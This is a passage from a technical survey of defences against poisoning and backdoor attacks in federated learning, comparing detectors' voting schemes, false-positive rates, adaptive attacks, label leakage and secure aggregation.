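In DevGuard, the server repeats the thresholding procedure on $K$ random subsets and marks a client as malicious only if it flags the client in more than $K/2$ of them. Yan and colleagues call this randomized majority voting and say it makes detection more reliable.

If the votes were independent, the gain would be large. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of flagging a certain honest client. With 11 runs, at least six have to flag it, and the probability of that is

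$$\sum_{j=6}^{11}\binom{11}{j}\,0.1^{\,j}\,0.9^{\,11-j} \approx 0.03\%.$$

Voting would also raise a 90% chance of catching an attacker to 99.97%. But it makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so a 40% chance of catching the attacker in a single run would fall to 25% with voting.

The votes aren't independent, however, because they all depend on the same submitted heads. How much the votes overlap depends on what the subsets contain, which neither the slides nor the abstract specifies.

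The subsets might contain clients, in which case the server would recalculate the split with some scores left out. This could help a client near the cut-off, but not the client with the highest score, because every split puts that client in the malicious group. In the example with one outlier, the server flags the outlier in every subset of eight clients that includes it.

Drawing subsets of clients also affects how the server should count votes. If each subset contains half the clients, an attacker appears in about half of the runs. Even if the server flags the attacker every time it appears, the chance of it being flagged in at least six of 11 runs is only 50%. The server could use larger subsets, count only the runs in which a client took part, or apply each subset's cut-off to all clients.

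The subsets might instead contain classes, so that each run sums the deviance over a different part of the label set. This would protect an honest client whose head is poor on one rare class, because many runs would leave that class out, but it would protect a label flipper for the same reason. If the attack damages one of 100 classes and each run uses 50, the damage is visible in only half of the runs, and the attacker escapes about half the time.

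A third possibility is to draw new reference examples for each class. Each vote would then test the same heads on different images, which would reduce errors caused by an unlucky choice of references. This seems the most useful of the three, but the server would need a supply of labelled examples. New references still wouldn't help an honest client whose head consistently differs from the others. To measure what the vote adds, Yan and colleagues would need to compare detection rates with and without it on the same heads.

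### Voting over rounds

Some detectors instead collect votes over several rounds. In LayerCAM-AE, which Zheng and colleagues proposed, the server runs a test image through every client's model. A visualization method called LayerCAM then produces a heat map of the parts of the image that support each model's prediction. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it, processes all the heat maps. A map is suspicious if its reconstruction error is above the cut-off, which is the mean error plus $\beta$ standard deviations.

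Every third round, the server removes clients flagged in at least two of the last three rounds. If errors were independent between rounds, this would reduce a 10% false-flag rate to 2.8%. But in the other two rounds the server uses only that round's flags, so the vote protects an honest client in only one round out of three.

In tests on whole models, with 21 honest clients and three attackers, the result depended on $\beta$:

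| $\beta$ | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 31.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 100% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 83.3% | 0% |

The masking effect would predict the fall at 2.5. With this detector's formula for the standard deviation, three equal attackers among 24 clients can be at most 2.65 standard deviations above the mean. A three-sigma cut-off would therefore have missed all three, even though their average reconstruction error in one run was 0.214, compared with about 0.007 for honest clients.

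Even with voting, the FPR on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, was 23.8%, with a TPR of 92.8%. Zheng and colleagues explain that some honest clients had no examples of the class in the server's test image, so their heat maps looked unusual. The published algorithm uses the same image in every round, so these clients lack the class each time. Choosing an image from a different class each round would make the votes less dependent on one another. The researchers tested versions without LayerCAM and without the autoencoder, but none without voting, so its contribution is unknown.

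LayerCAM-AE would get less information about each client if the backbone were frozen, because the feature maps for a given image would be the same for every client. With a linear head on averaged feature maps, as in ResNet-50, the heat map for class $c$ would differ between clients only through the positive weights in row $w_c$. Each image would test only one row of the head, so the server would need at least one image per class to check every row.

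### Voting over parameters

DevGuard and LayerCAM-AE use voting to check a detector that already works alone, whereas *FedCmp*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), uses the votes themselves to detect attackers. The server randomly selects 40 parameters from one layer. For each parameter, it groups the clients' values into three clusters, merges these into a lower and an upper group of roughly equal size, and gives one vote to every client in the lower group. An attacker can end up with unusually many or unusually few votes, so receiving a vote does not in itself mark a client as malicious.

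An honest client should be in the lower group for some parameters and the upper group for others. If its group were random for each parameter, the client would get about 20 votes, give or take three. Attackers who shift every parameter slightly downwards might each get close to 40, although no single value looks extreme. The server then splits the vote counts into two clusters and keeps the larger one.

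Wang and colleagues trained whole models, with 20 clients per round, eight of them malicious. On handwritten digits, FedCmp worked best when it took its parameters from the final layer. Against five kinds of model poisoning, its FPR was at most 0.83% and its TPR at least 99%. (The paper defines false positives the other way round, as malicious updates that the server accepts.) Taking parameters from the first layer instead gave an FPR of 37% and a TPR of 35% against one of the attacks. The final-layer result is encouraging for head-only training, where the server receives only that layer.

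The number of clusters also strongly affects detection. Against another attack, using five clusters per parameter instead of three raised the FPR from 0% to 41% and lowered the TPR from 100% to 22%.

Votes from weights in the same row of a head may also be less independent than FedCmp needs. Many backbones produce features that are never negative, so a client without circles pushes the weights in the "circle" row down together, and its votes on those weights tend to agree. A client with only one class could do this in nine of ten rows and end up with a vote count like an attacker's.

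Like DevGuard's split, FedCmp's final step always creates two groups, so it removes at least one client even when all are honest. On pictures of clothing, accuracy was lower without an attack (85.7%) than under the five attacks (86.0% to 87.1%), because the server removed honest clients when there were no attackers to remove. Wang and colleagues say that it removes only a few honest clients, but their published error rates start at 5% malicious clients and so don't cover the case with no attackers. They also acknowledge that FedCmp has limited success against poisoned data and backdoors, which are the main concern when only the head is trained.

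### Voting by clients

In an older approach, *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), a random group of clients test each new global model on their own data and vote on whether to reject it. Each client compares the model's error rates for every class with those of recent global models, and votes to reject if the change is larger than the variation among earlier models would suggest. If enough clients vote to reject, the server discards the round's update and keeps the previous model.

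The validators' votes in BaFFLe come from different datasets, so their errors should overlap less than those of repeated tests on one set of scores. The server can also accept every update when nothing looks wrong. Validators test only the combined model, so BaFFLe is compatible with secure aggregation.

However, some validators may be malicious. If three out of ten are, the server should require at least four votes to reject a model, so that the three can't block clean updates on their own. It should require no more than seven, so that the honest validators can reject a poisoned model without the other three. Even with an honest majority, voting can fail to protect a rare class, because if only one hospital can see the damage to that class, it has only one vote.

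Andreina and colleagues report 100% detection with an FPR below 5% on whole models, although no validator had examples of the backdoor. These rates are for accepting or rejecting updates, not for identifying malicious clients. The tests used model replacement, which can insert a backdoor in a single round and may noticeably disturb predictions for some classes. A backdoor that grows slowly in a head would be harder to notice. In the sketch experiment with five malicious clients, accuracy fell by only about half a point over 50 rounds, so it changed very little from one round to the next.

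BaFFLe also never identifies the attacker, who can return in a later round. If 10% of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients per round, about 65% of rounds include at least one attacker. A server that detected every attack would discard about two thirds of its training rounds, along with the honest clients' work. In a federation of ten hospitals that all take part in every round, one persistent attacker could stop training.

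## How accurate are the detectors, and what do their error rates mean in use?

Yan and colleagues report that FedRACE reached a true positive rate (TPR) of up to 99.3% with a false positive rate (FPR) below 1.2%. This is the most direct evidence of how well a server can detect malicious clients when the backbone is frozen. They tested FedRACE on FedScale, a platform for simulating federated learning, with the image datasets CIFAR-100, Food-101 (101 kinds of dishes) and Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy on clean images was 76–77% on CIFAR-100 and 56–57% on Food-101, which they say was higher than with any competing defence.

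FedRACE's TPR of "up to" 99.3% is its best result, and a detector's best result can be a poor guide to the rest. In the whole-model tests in *FedSurrogate*, FLShield caught 99.0% of attackers who used an ordinary trigger on pictures of clothing, and flagged only 1.0% of honest clients. On the same pictures, it caught 6.8% of attackers who used Neurotoxin, an attack that hides the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. On CIFAR-10 it caught about 12% whatever the attack. "A TPR of up to 99.0%" would still be a true description of FLShield. The FedRACE abstract doesn't give the lowest TPR, or specify whether the FPR stayed below 1.2% in every test or only in the best one.

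### When attackers are rare

Suppose a detector matched FedRACE's best rates in every round. If $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, the share of its flags that are correct, called precision, is

$$\frac{f\cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{f\cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (n-f)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

The table gives the expected results for one round with a TPR of 99.3%. The last two columns show the results if the FPR were 10% instead.

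| Malicious clients | Attackers caught | Honest clients flagged (FPR 1.2%) | Precision | Honest clients flagged (FPR 10%) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 19.9 | 1.0 | 95% | 8.0 | 71% |
| 5 of 100 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 81% | 9.5 | 34% |
| 1 of 100 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 46% | 9.9 | 9% |
| 1 of 1,000 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 8% | 99.9 | 1% |
| 0 of 100 | 0 | 1.2 | 0% | 10.0 | 0% |

With one attacker among 100 clients, the server almost always catches the attacker, but more than half of the clients it flags are honest. Raising the TPR to 100% would leave precision at 46%, whereas lowering the FPR to 0.1% would raise it to 91%. When attackers are rare, reducing false positives therefore improves precision much more than slightly raising the TPR.

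The base-rate fallacy, in this setting, is judging an alarm without considering how rare attacks are. *Base-Rate Fallacy* (Axelsson, 2000) discusses it for network intrusion detection systems. According to the blog of DTRAP, a journal on digital threats, the fallacy is very common in cybersecurity research.

This problem rarely appears in papers on federated learning because they usually test with many attackers. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and describes 20% malicious clients as a common benchmark. Only 24% of the papers tested large federations of phones or similar devices, where attackers are likely to be much rarer.

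### Errors over many rounds

False positives also add up over time. If errors were independent from round to round, the chance that the server flags a given honest client at least once in 100 rounds would be

$$1 - 0.988^{100} \approx 70\%.$$

The harm this does depends on how the server treats a flagged client. Suppose 80 honest clients and 20 attackers all take part in each of 100 rounds. If the server excludes a flagged client for that round only, it loses about one honest update per round and accepts 0.7% of the attackers' 2,000 updates, or about 14. If it excludes a client permanently after the first flag, it accepts on average only 0.14 malicious updates in total, but expels about 56 of the 80 honest clients by the end.

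FLDetector is a defence that predicts each client's next update from earlier ones. As Khan and colleagues describe it, the server stops training when it detects a malicious client, removes that client and starts again. A false positive therefore discards every client's work. With 100 honest clients and a false positive rate of 1.2%, about 70% of rounds would contain at least one false flag.

With AntiFLipper's six-flag rule, the server would expel only about 0.1% of honest clients within 100 rounds, and it would expel most attackers after the sixth round. But this also assumes that errors are independent. In the example, an FPR of 1.2% amounts to 96 false flags over 100 rounds. These could be spread over 56 clients or all fall on one. The FPR would be the same, but in the second case the rule would expel that client almost as fast as it would an attacker.

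Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, found that wrongful rejections concentrate on a few clients. Their detector, FedMAST, combines several measurements of each update with the client's history. They tested it on a small ResNet with all layers trained on CIFAR-10, drawing ten of 100 clients in each round. Across six backdoor attacks, FedMAST rejected 13.5% of honest updates. The rate was 69.2% for five of the clients, which implies about 10% for the rest. A client with a 69.2% rejection rate would be flagged six times after being drawn about nine times.

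In a test of one attack on more skewed data ($\alpha = 0.3$), the five worst-affected honest clients had a rejection rate of 83.0%, compared with 19.0% for the other honest clients. Their mixes of classes were ordinary, so a correction for class mix like AntiFLipper's would probably not have helped them. The global model's accuracy fell only from 95.7% before the attack to 95.3% in the last round, so the rejections would have been hard to notice from accuracy alone. Measuring results for each client would expose this kind of error, but only 4% of the papers in Khan and colleagues' survey did so.

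### How FedSurrogate reduces false positives

*FedSurrogate* is designed to avoid flagging honest clients whose data are unusual. The server first finds the five layers in which clients' updates differ most in direction. It clusters the clients by their updates to those layers and provisionally trusts the largest cluster. It then scores how well each client's model aligns with the average update, and averages this score over the rounds. It can use these scores to move suspicious clients out of the trusted group and honest ones into it.

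The server replaces the five suspicious layers of each remaining suspect's model with those of the most similar trusted client, and includes the result at 30% of the normal weight. An honest client that is wrongly flagged can therefore still contribute through its other layers.

In the experiments, 20 clients, four of them malicious, trained whole models at $\alpha = 0.5$. Across four datasets and three backdoor attacks, the TPR was at least 98.8%. The FPR was 1.1–1.2% on the handwritten digit and clothing datasets and 2.3–9.1% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. FLAME caught as many attackers but flagged about 32% of honest clients. Snowball, a defence that clusters clients repeatedly, also caught almost every attacker but flagged 87.6% of honest clients. With Snowball, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 54.9%.

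These are good results, but the abstract's figure of an FPR below 10% for all datasets and attack types does not cover every test. The FPR reached 16.4% on CIFAR-10 in a separate test against an attack that poisons only the layers a backdoor needs. There were only 16 honest clients, so flagging one of them in every round would add 6.25 points to the FPR. An FPR of 9.1% could mean that the server occasionally rejected each of them or that it nearly always rejected the same one.

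The choice of cut-off also mattered. On CIFAR-10, the TPR was 99.8% at both the lowest cut-off and the one the researchers chose, but the FPR fell from 24.7% to 3.7%. The researchers could compare cut-offs because they knew which clients were malicious. Someone running a real server wouldn't know this and may pick a worse one. The published description of the scores is also inconsistent. Honest clients are supposed to have high alignment scores, but under the rules, clients with high scores are removed from the trusted group and those with low scores are readmitted. Anyone reimplementing the method would have to work out which is right.

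If the head is a single linear layer, replacing the suspicious layer would replace everything the client sent, so an honest client that was wrongly flagged would contribute nothing of its own. The server could still average scores over rounds.

### Detection rates and attack success

An attack can succeed even when a detector catches most of the malicious updates. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests attacks and defences under common conditions. Its CIFAR-10 experiments trained a whole ResNet-18 with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and drew ten clients at random each round. A detector called BackdoorIndicator caught 99.3% of malicious updates from an attack called IBA, but the attack success rate (ASR) was still 100%.

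BackdoorIndicator seems to have flagged nearly every client, which would help explain its high TPR. Its precision was only 13.5%. Rounds with at least one attacker averaged about 1.5 attackers among the ten clients, so flagging every client in those rounds would give a precision of about 15%.

The ASR has a different explanation. The attacker in IBA optimizes the trigger against the global model, and Dao and colleagues found that these triggers could fool the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning began. Excluding malicious clients can't prevent that part of the attack, as with the triggers that Arazzi and colleagues tested on frozen backbones.

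An attack can succeed even if the detector misses only a small number of malicious updates. In a test by Subramanian and colleagues, four of every ten clients each planted part of a trigger. FLAME rejected 84% of malicious updates and 18% of honest ones, which reduced the attackers' share of accepted updates from 40% to about 11%, but the ASR was still 89.5%. In the head-only sketch experiment, by contrast, one attacker with about 10% of the weight had almost no effect in 50 rounds. The attacks and the length of training differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that training only the head is safer. It does mean that a TPR of 84% could be adequate in one federation and nearly useless in another.

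A defense can also stop most of a backdoor's effect without detecting any malicious clients, as FLTrust did in the sketch experiment, where its TPR was zero. Researchers therefore need to report the ASR alongside the detection rates, as well as the ASR of an unpoisoned model. They also need to give the number of training rounds, because a backdoor may still be growing when training stops, as it was for Perifanis and Pavlidis.

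### Why published figures can't be ranked

Three studies tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 against a trigger divided among several attackers. All trained whole models, but their results have little in common:

| Tests published with | Clients per round | Malicious clients per round | $\alpha$ | TPR | FPR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSurrogate | 20 | 4 | 0.5 | 99.8% | 31.9% | 2.1% |
| FedMAST | 10 | 4 | 0.9 | 84% | 18% | 89.5% |
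| BackFed | 10 | about 1.5 | 0.5 | 35.6% | about 45% | 49.6% |

Dao and colleagues report precision instead of an FPR for rounds with attackers, so the 45% FPR is an estimate based on their precision of 11.7%. By that estimate, FLAME was more likely to flag an honest client than a malicious one.

Much of the variation in FPR comes from how FLAME works. It looks for a cluster containing more than half of the clients and drops the rest. In the FedSurrogate tests, its FPR was between 31.4% and 32.0% for every dataset and attack, or about five of the 16 honest clients. We would expect this if FLAME kept a bare majority of 11 clients and dropped nine, including all four attackers. In both of the other studies, which had ten clients per round, it dropped between four and five. When more of the dropped clients are attackers, fewer are honest, so adding attackers to a test can by itself lower FLAME's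 FPR. If all 20 clients in a round were honest, the same rule would flag nine of them, or 45%.

The differences in TPR are probably due more to the attacks. In the FedSurrogate tests, malicious clients trained for five passes over their data and honest clients for two, which may have made the malicious updates easier to recognize. In BackFed, the attack started after the model had converged, and most rounds that included any attackers had only one or two.

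The timing of an attack can reverse the ranking of two defenses. When Dao and colleagues had attackers poison the model repeatedly with a fixed trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) was 5.1% with Krum and 82.6% with the trimmed mean. When the attackers instead submitted enlarged updates in a single round, the ASR was 75.8% with Krum and 0.8% with the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean removes enlarged updates because they are extreme, but Krum tends to select them because they lie close together.

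Dao and colleagues also found errors in published code. The code for the 3DFed attack miscalculated distances in a defence it was tested against, which made the defence much worse at detecting malicious updates. Most implementations added the trigger after preprocessing the image, although a real attacker would have to add it before.

The same term can refer to different quantities. BackFed measures the false positive rate (FPR) only in rounds without attackers, while the FedSurrogate figures come from rounds in which attackers were always present. AntiFLipper's results count clients expelled by the end of training, so they leave out a client that was falsely flagged five times but not expelled.

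Results can also vary by chance between runs. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) compared backdoor defences for federated intrusion detection. A pilot with three random seeds suggested a large, statistically significant difference between defences on one dataset, but with six seeds it was no longer significant. Many detection rates in this field come with no indication of how much they vary between runs.

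Independent tests can also contradict a method's original evaluation. Dou and colleagues reported that SafeFL outperformed existing detectors. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), which proposes a competing method, found SafeFL to be the weakest detector it tested on a dataset of tweets. SafeFL's detection rate was below 0.7 for most attacks when few clients were malicious. The two evaluations used different data, and researchers with a rival method have reason to prefer such a result, so it remains unclear which evaluation is more representative.

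FedRACE appears to have had even less outside testing. The FedSurrogate and FedMAST comparisons don't include it, and no other group seems to have published a replication. Comparing its results with those of FedSurrogate or FedMAST would also be misleading. On CIFAR-100, for example, FedRACE's accuracy of 76–77% is about ten points higher than FedSurrogate's 66.7%, but FedRACE starts from a large pretrained backbone, which alone could account for the difference.

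## What can defeat these detectors or prevent their use?

Many of the detection rates above were measured against attackers who did not try to evade the detector. They also depend on the server being able to inspect every client's head. A federation concerned about privacy may not allow this, because a head reveals something about the data it was trained on.

### Staying close to honest updates

An attacker who knows how the server scores clients can keep each malicious update close to the honest ones, spread the poisoning over several clients or rounds, or control so many clients that malicious updates look normal. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well defences work against an attacker who knows the defence and its settings, sees every honest update before submitting its own, and stays as close to those updates as the defence requires. A real attacker is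 unlikely to know that much, but a defence that withstands this one should also withstand weaker ones.

In tests with 20 clients training a whole ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one to four malicious clients were enough to break each defence when it was used alone.

Fenaux and colleagues explain this by the distance $\delta$ between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Outlier detection and robust aggregation stop backdoors whose $\delta$ is above some limit $\delta_1$. A backdoor with a smaller $\delta$ gets through, but if its $\delta$ is below a second limit, $\delta_2$, it is embedded so weakly that the server can remove it by training the global model a little longer on clean data. If $\delta_1$ is 5 and $\delta_2$ is 3, a server that uses both methods is vulnerable only to backdoors whose $\delta$ is between 3 and 5. If $\delta_2$ is at least as large as $\delta_1$, the two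 methods cover every value of $\delta$.

They therefore combined each defence with fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images, which is 4% of the training data and slightly less than the average client had. They counted a defence as broken once ASR reached about 50%. The last column gives the ASR with the number of attackers needed to break the combination, or with eight if eight did not break it.

| Defence | Attackers needed, alone | ASR with eight attackers, alone | Attackers needed, with fine-tuning | ASR, with fine-tuning |
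|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | 98.3% | more than 8 | 13.7% |
| Krum | 1 | 100.0% | more than 8 | 26.9% |
| Multi-Metrics (combines three distance measures) | 4 | 99.3% | more than 8 | 35.5% |
| Norm bounding (limits each update's length) | 1 | 100.0% | 4 | 67.9% |
| Median of means (takes the median of group averages) | 2 | 100.0% | 2 | 84.7% |
| Fine-tuning only | 1 | 98.7% | n/a | n/a |

Three of the combinations worked against adaptive attackers, including on non-IID data and handwritten digits. But an ASR of 35.5% means the trigger still works on about one image in three, whereas the same combination kept ASR below 4% against attackers who didn't adapt. Fine-tuning also lowers accuracy, which was 75–80% with the three successful combinations and 83% with no defence.

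The attackers in these tests optimized their updates to evade the detector, but not to survive the fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, because the best attack in both cases is the largest deviation the detector accepts. That is true only if $\delta$ alone determines whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on clean images doesn't remove a backdoor from a linear head. In the star-and-donut example, the backdoor would remain because clean images of stars and donuts never correct the weight it depends on, however small the updates that built it up. Weight decay, or clean images that vary in the trigger's direction, would weaken the backdoor, but a server shouldn't assume that clean fine-tuning repairs a poisoned head.

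Relying on clean data is also a problem because a server with 2,000 labelled examples and a good pretrained backbone might be able to train a reasonable head without any clients.

A small model may make it harder for attackers to evade detection. Two attackers defeated FLAME on ResNet-18, but it took eight on a much smaller network trained on handwritten digits. Fenaux and colleagues attribute this difference to the easier task and the smaller number of parameters. A head has even fewer parameters, but a small model may not help every detector, since a single attacker defeated Krum on both networks.

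### Hiding one signal may expose another

Subramanian and colleagues designed FedMAST on the idea that an attacker who hides one sign of a backdoor tends to make another more visible. The server takes 22 measurements of each update and expresses each as a distance $z$ from the clients' median, in units of the scaled MAD. It also combines some measurements in pairs. A client's pair score is

$$\max_{(a,b)} \sqrt{z_a^2 + z_b^2}.$$

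One pair of measures is how closely the update follows the average direction and how evenly the change to the head is spread over different directions. Suppose an attacker has $z$ values of 3 and 1 on these measures, for a combined score of 3.2. If it bends its update towards the average, the first value falls to 0.5 but the second rises to 4. The score is then 4.0, so the attacker looks more suspicious than before.

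The server rejects a client when at least two of three scores are too high: the pair score, a score for the current round, and a comparison with earlier accepted updates. It can also reject a client if the structure of its backbone layers drifts slowly over many rounds.

Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST against an attack designed to target its own measurements. The attacker estimates what honest updates look like but can't see the real ones, the cut-offs or the server's records, so it knows less than the attacker in *Hammer and Anvil*. Over the last 100 of 200 rounds, the attack success rate averaged 99.8% under FedAvg, 26.2% under FLAME and 0.95% under FedMAST, which rejected every malicious update.

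Results for individual attacks support using several kinds of evidence. The drift score flagged 89% of the malicious updates in an attack that imitates honest updates layer by layer, while no other score flagged more than 1.8%. For an attack called 3DFed, the drift score flagged none of the malicious updates and the other scores flagged all of them. Without the drift score, the TPR against the layer-by-layer attack fell from 99.7% to 29.6%, and ASR rose from 1.2% to 24.1%. The pairs seem to matter less, since removing them lowered the TPR from 99% to 92% in a test of a different attack.

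FedMAST also had the advantage of starting with records from 50 rounds without attackers. In a test without these records, it accepted the malicious updates in the first two rounds, and the attack success rate reached about 20%. It rejected all 98 malicious updates that followed. Subramanian and colleagues have not tested attackers who return under new identities or who optimize directly against the drift score.

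FedMAST would need a redesign for head-only training. Clients in its experiments trained all of a small ResNet, and its drift score uses only backbone layers, which don't change when frozen. Only one of its four pairs, which combines direction with the spread of the change to the head, would be unaffected.

When clients train only a head, the server could check both its weights and its predictions. The backdoor with the weak trigger leaves predictions for clean stars and donuts unchanged, but it needs a weight of 9 in a head whose other weights are at most 2. The server would therefore be able to detect the attacker from the large weight, even though the predictions look normal. But if the backbone responds strongly to the trigger, with $d = (0, 0, 4)$, a weight just above 1 is enough. Then neither the weights nor the predictions would stand out unless some other class uses the third feature.

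### Spreading the poison and forming a majority

In a distributed backdoor, each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger, and the attacker later uses the whole trigger. Researchers have often reported that this makes a backdoor stronger and harder to detect. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, point out that the usual comparison, between several attackers with pieces of the trigger and one attacker with all of it, changes both the number of attackers and whether the trigger is split. They separated the two effects in 875 runs that trained whole models.

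Adding attackers raised ASR by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average, depending on the set-up. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points once the researchers had tuned both versions equally. Splitting did not help attackers evade defences either. On CIFAR-10, with four malicious clients in a population of 100, ASR was lower with a split trigger under all three defences that filter or reweight updates:

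| Defence | ASR, whole trigger | ASR, split trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% |

These figures may understate the danger of a split trigger. Models trained on the pieces often responded to one piece alone. The median ASR for a single piece was 86% of the ASR for the whole trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. None of 15 earlier papers that used this attack as a test had measured the pieces separately.

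A few attackers can do almost as much damage as many if they contribute repeatedly. In one test, a single attacker who contributed four times came within 6.1 points of the attack success rate of four attackers who contributed once each. The total number of malicious updates the server accepts during training therefore matters more than how many clients sent them, which is a reason to exclude attackers permanently rather than discard their updates one at a time.

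Once malicious clients form a majority, a detector that only compares clients with one another starts to flag the honest ones. The server then needs an outside reference, such as a root dataset or records of earlier rounds. FedMAST's records helped when five of the ten clients in each round were malicious. The attack success rate averaged 8.2%, compared with 1.3% with one malicious client, but it reached 14.3% in the final round. In the sketch experiment, FLTrust's root dataset limited the backdoor when five clients were malicious but gave little protection when all ten were. FL-PLAS tolerates 90% malicious clients by keeping classifiers private, which isn't possible when clients share only the head.

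None of the adaptive attacks in these studies targeted a model in which only the head was trained. Perifanis and Pavlidis, who trained only heads, list adaptive attackers as future work.

### What a head reveals about its client

Class-level detectors work because a client's labels affect its head in a predictable way, which also lets a server infer the labels. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested how much a server could learn if it followed the protocol but analysed everything it received.

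Their first experiment was the five-drawing test described earlier, in which the bias entries alone gave away four of the five labels (line, circle, square, triangle and star). The client took one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, so the server could recover the exact gradient by dividing the update by $-\eta$. To find the fifth label, the researchers scored every possible set $S$ of five different classes:

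$$\mathrm{score}(S) = -\sum_{c\in S}\nabla_{b_c}L \;+\; \lambda\sum_{c\in S}\lVert\nabla_{w_c}L\rVert.$$

The second sum favours classes whose row of weights has a large gradient. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the correct set scored highest of the 252 candidates, at 0.660 against 0.646 for the runner-up.

The server picks the correct set only if $\lambda$ is between 0.00079 and 0.0188. Below that range, it picks "sun" instead of "line". Above it, "donut" enters the set, because the head had misclassified the circle as a donut with high confidence. A server that doesn't know the labels has no obvious way to choose $\lambda$, so the more dependable result is four correct labels out of five, which is still a serious leak if the labels are diagnoses.

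The server learned much less about the drawings than about their classes. It added noise to unrelated public sketches of the recovered classes, then adjusted them until they produced nearly the same gradient as the client's drawings. The results were typical examples of each class rather than copies. For example, the client's "triangle" was a single diagonal stroke, but the reconstruction was a proper triangle. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the reconstructions averaged 0.130 with the originals and 0.055 with drawings of the wrong class. Pixel by pixel, an empty black image was closer to the originals than the reconstructions were. Giving the server the true labels made no difference, which suggests that the head's gradient doesn't contain the missing detail.

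A client's head update can reveal an embedding even when the images reconstructed from it are poor. If the client takes one step on a single example, the gradient of any class's weight row is that class's bias gradient times the embedding $h$, so the server can recover $h$ exactly by dividing the row gradient by the bias gradient. The embedding of a face or a medical scan could be sensitive even if nobody can turn it back into a picture.

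Averaging clients' updates hides most of this. In a second experiment, the server received only the average of the updates from several clients, each with four to eight drawings, and had to estimate how many drawings of each class the clients had in total. The last column shows the result of assuming equal numbers of drawings in all ten classes.

| Clients averaged | Drawings | Labels recovered | Uninformed guess |
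|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 12 | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 28 | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 56 | 75.0% | 80.0% |

With five or more clients, the server did worse than the guess, but it still learned something about which classes were present. No client had T-shirts or donuts, and with two or more clients the server never assigned a drawing to either class. But it also assigned none to some common classes, including clouds, even though the ten clients had eight drawings of clouds.

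The results apply to one attack method, and a better one might recover more from the average. The researchers also chose drawings that were difficult for the model, which made the averages harder to interpret. However, the attack may be harder when clients take many training steps, as they usually do, because the server can't recover an exact gradient from them.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the clients' updates without revealing any individual update. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on random numbers that one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose two clients' updates to a weight are 2 and 5, and their shared random number is 40. One client sends 42 and the other sends −35. The server learns nothing useful from either number alone, but they add up to 7, the correct total. If every client first multiplies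 its update by its sample count, the server can still compute the FedAvg average.

This protects labels but also disables most of the detectors described so far, because the server can't measure distances between clients, compare one client's update with a trusted one, or run a client's head on reference embeddings. The server also can't tell who sent a malicious update, even a very large one.

Some weaker protections remain possible. Fenaux and colleagues note that clients can use zero-knowledge proofs to show that their updates are below a maximum length. But in their tests, a single adaptive attacker defeated this kind of limit, with an attack success rate of 90.5%. Another method uses only secure sums to approximate the geometric median, a centre that outliers hardly affect. This limits attackers' influence but can't identify them.

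### Testing groups of clients

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) adapts an idea from medical testing, in which a laboratory mixes several people's samples and tests the mixture. The server assigns clients to overlapping groups and uses secure aggregation within each, so it sees one combined model per group. It tests these models and uses the pattern of results to work out which clients are probably malicious.

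For example, clients 1, 2 and 4 might form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 another. If only the first group tests positive, the second group's negative result clears client 2, leaving clients 1 and 4 as suspects. If both test positive, client 2 could be the only attacker, or each group could contain a different attacker. Testing more groups would help settle this.

To test the groups, the server measures each combined model's performance on a small validation dataset and uses PCA to reduce its last layer to one number. It clusters the groups by these two values and treats the best-performing cluster as free of attackers. It then calculates how likely each client is to be malicious, allowing for some wrong test results.

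Overlapping groups can weaken privacy, because the server can subtract one sum from another. If one group contained clients 1, 2 and 3 and another only 1 and 2, the difference would be client 3's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues proved that FedGT is as private as secure aggregation among $r$ clients, where $r$ is the smallest number of clients left in any combination of the group sums. In the five-client example, each sum includes three clients and their difference involves four, so $r$ is 3. In the sketch experiment, averages of five clients gave no useful information about label counts but averages of two gave some, so groups of three may be too small.

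Larger groups are more private but more likely to contain an attacker. If three of 15 clients are malicious, a random group of five has a 26% chance of containing none of them. With five malicious clients, the chance is 8%. If every group tests positive, the server flags all the clients, including the honest ones.

Xhemrishi and colleagues tested FedGT on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and images of skin lesions. They report that it identified attackers with few misses and false alarms, and clearly outperformed the geometric median in several settings. In one test, 15 clients trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 rounds while some of them flipped labels.

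The extra communication is modest because the server tests groups in only one round. Eight groups of five would add 40 uploads to the 450 that 15 clients send in 30 rounds. But a client that behaves honestly in the test round can attack later, and testing more often would require more uploads.

FedGT already examines the last layer, so in one respect it would suit head-only training. But combining five clients' heads reduces one attacker's effect to about a fifth. The three label flippers who did damage in the sketch federation changed their bias gradients by 0.21 on average, and grouping each of them with four honest clients would shrink this to about 0.04. Backdoors would be even harder to detect, because they barely affect performance on clean validation data.

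### Voting among groups of clients

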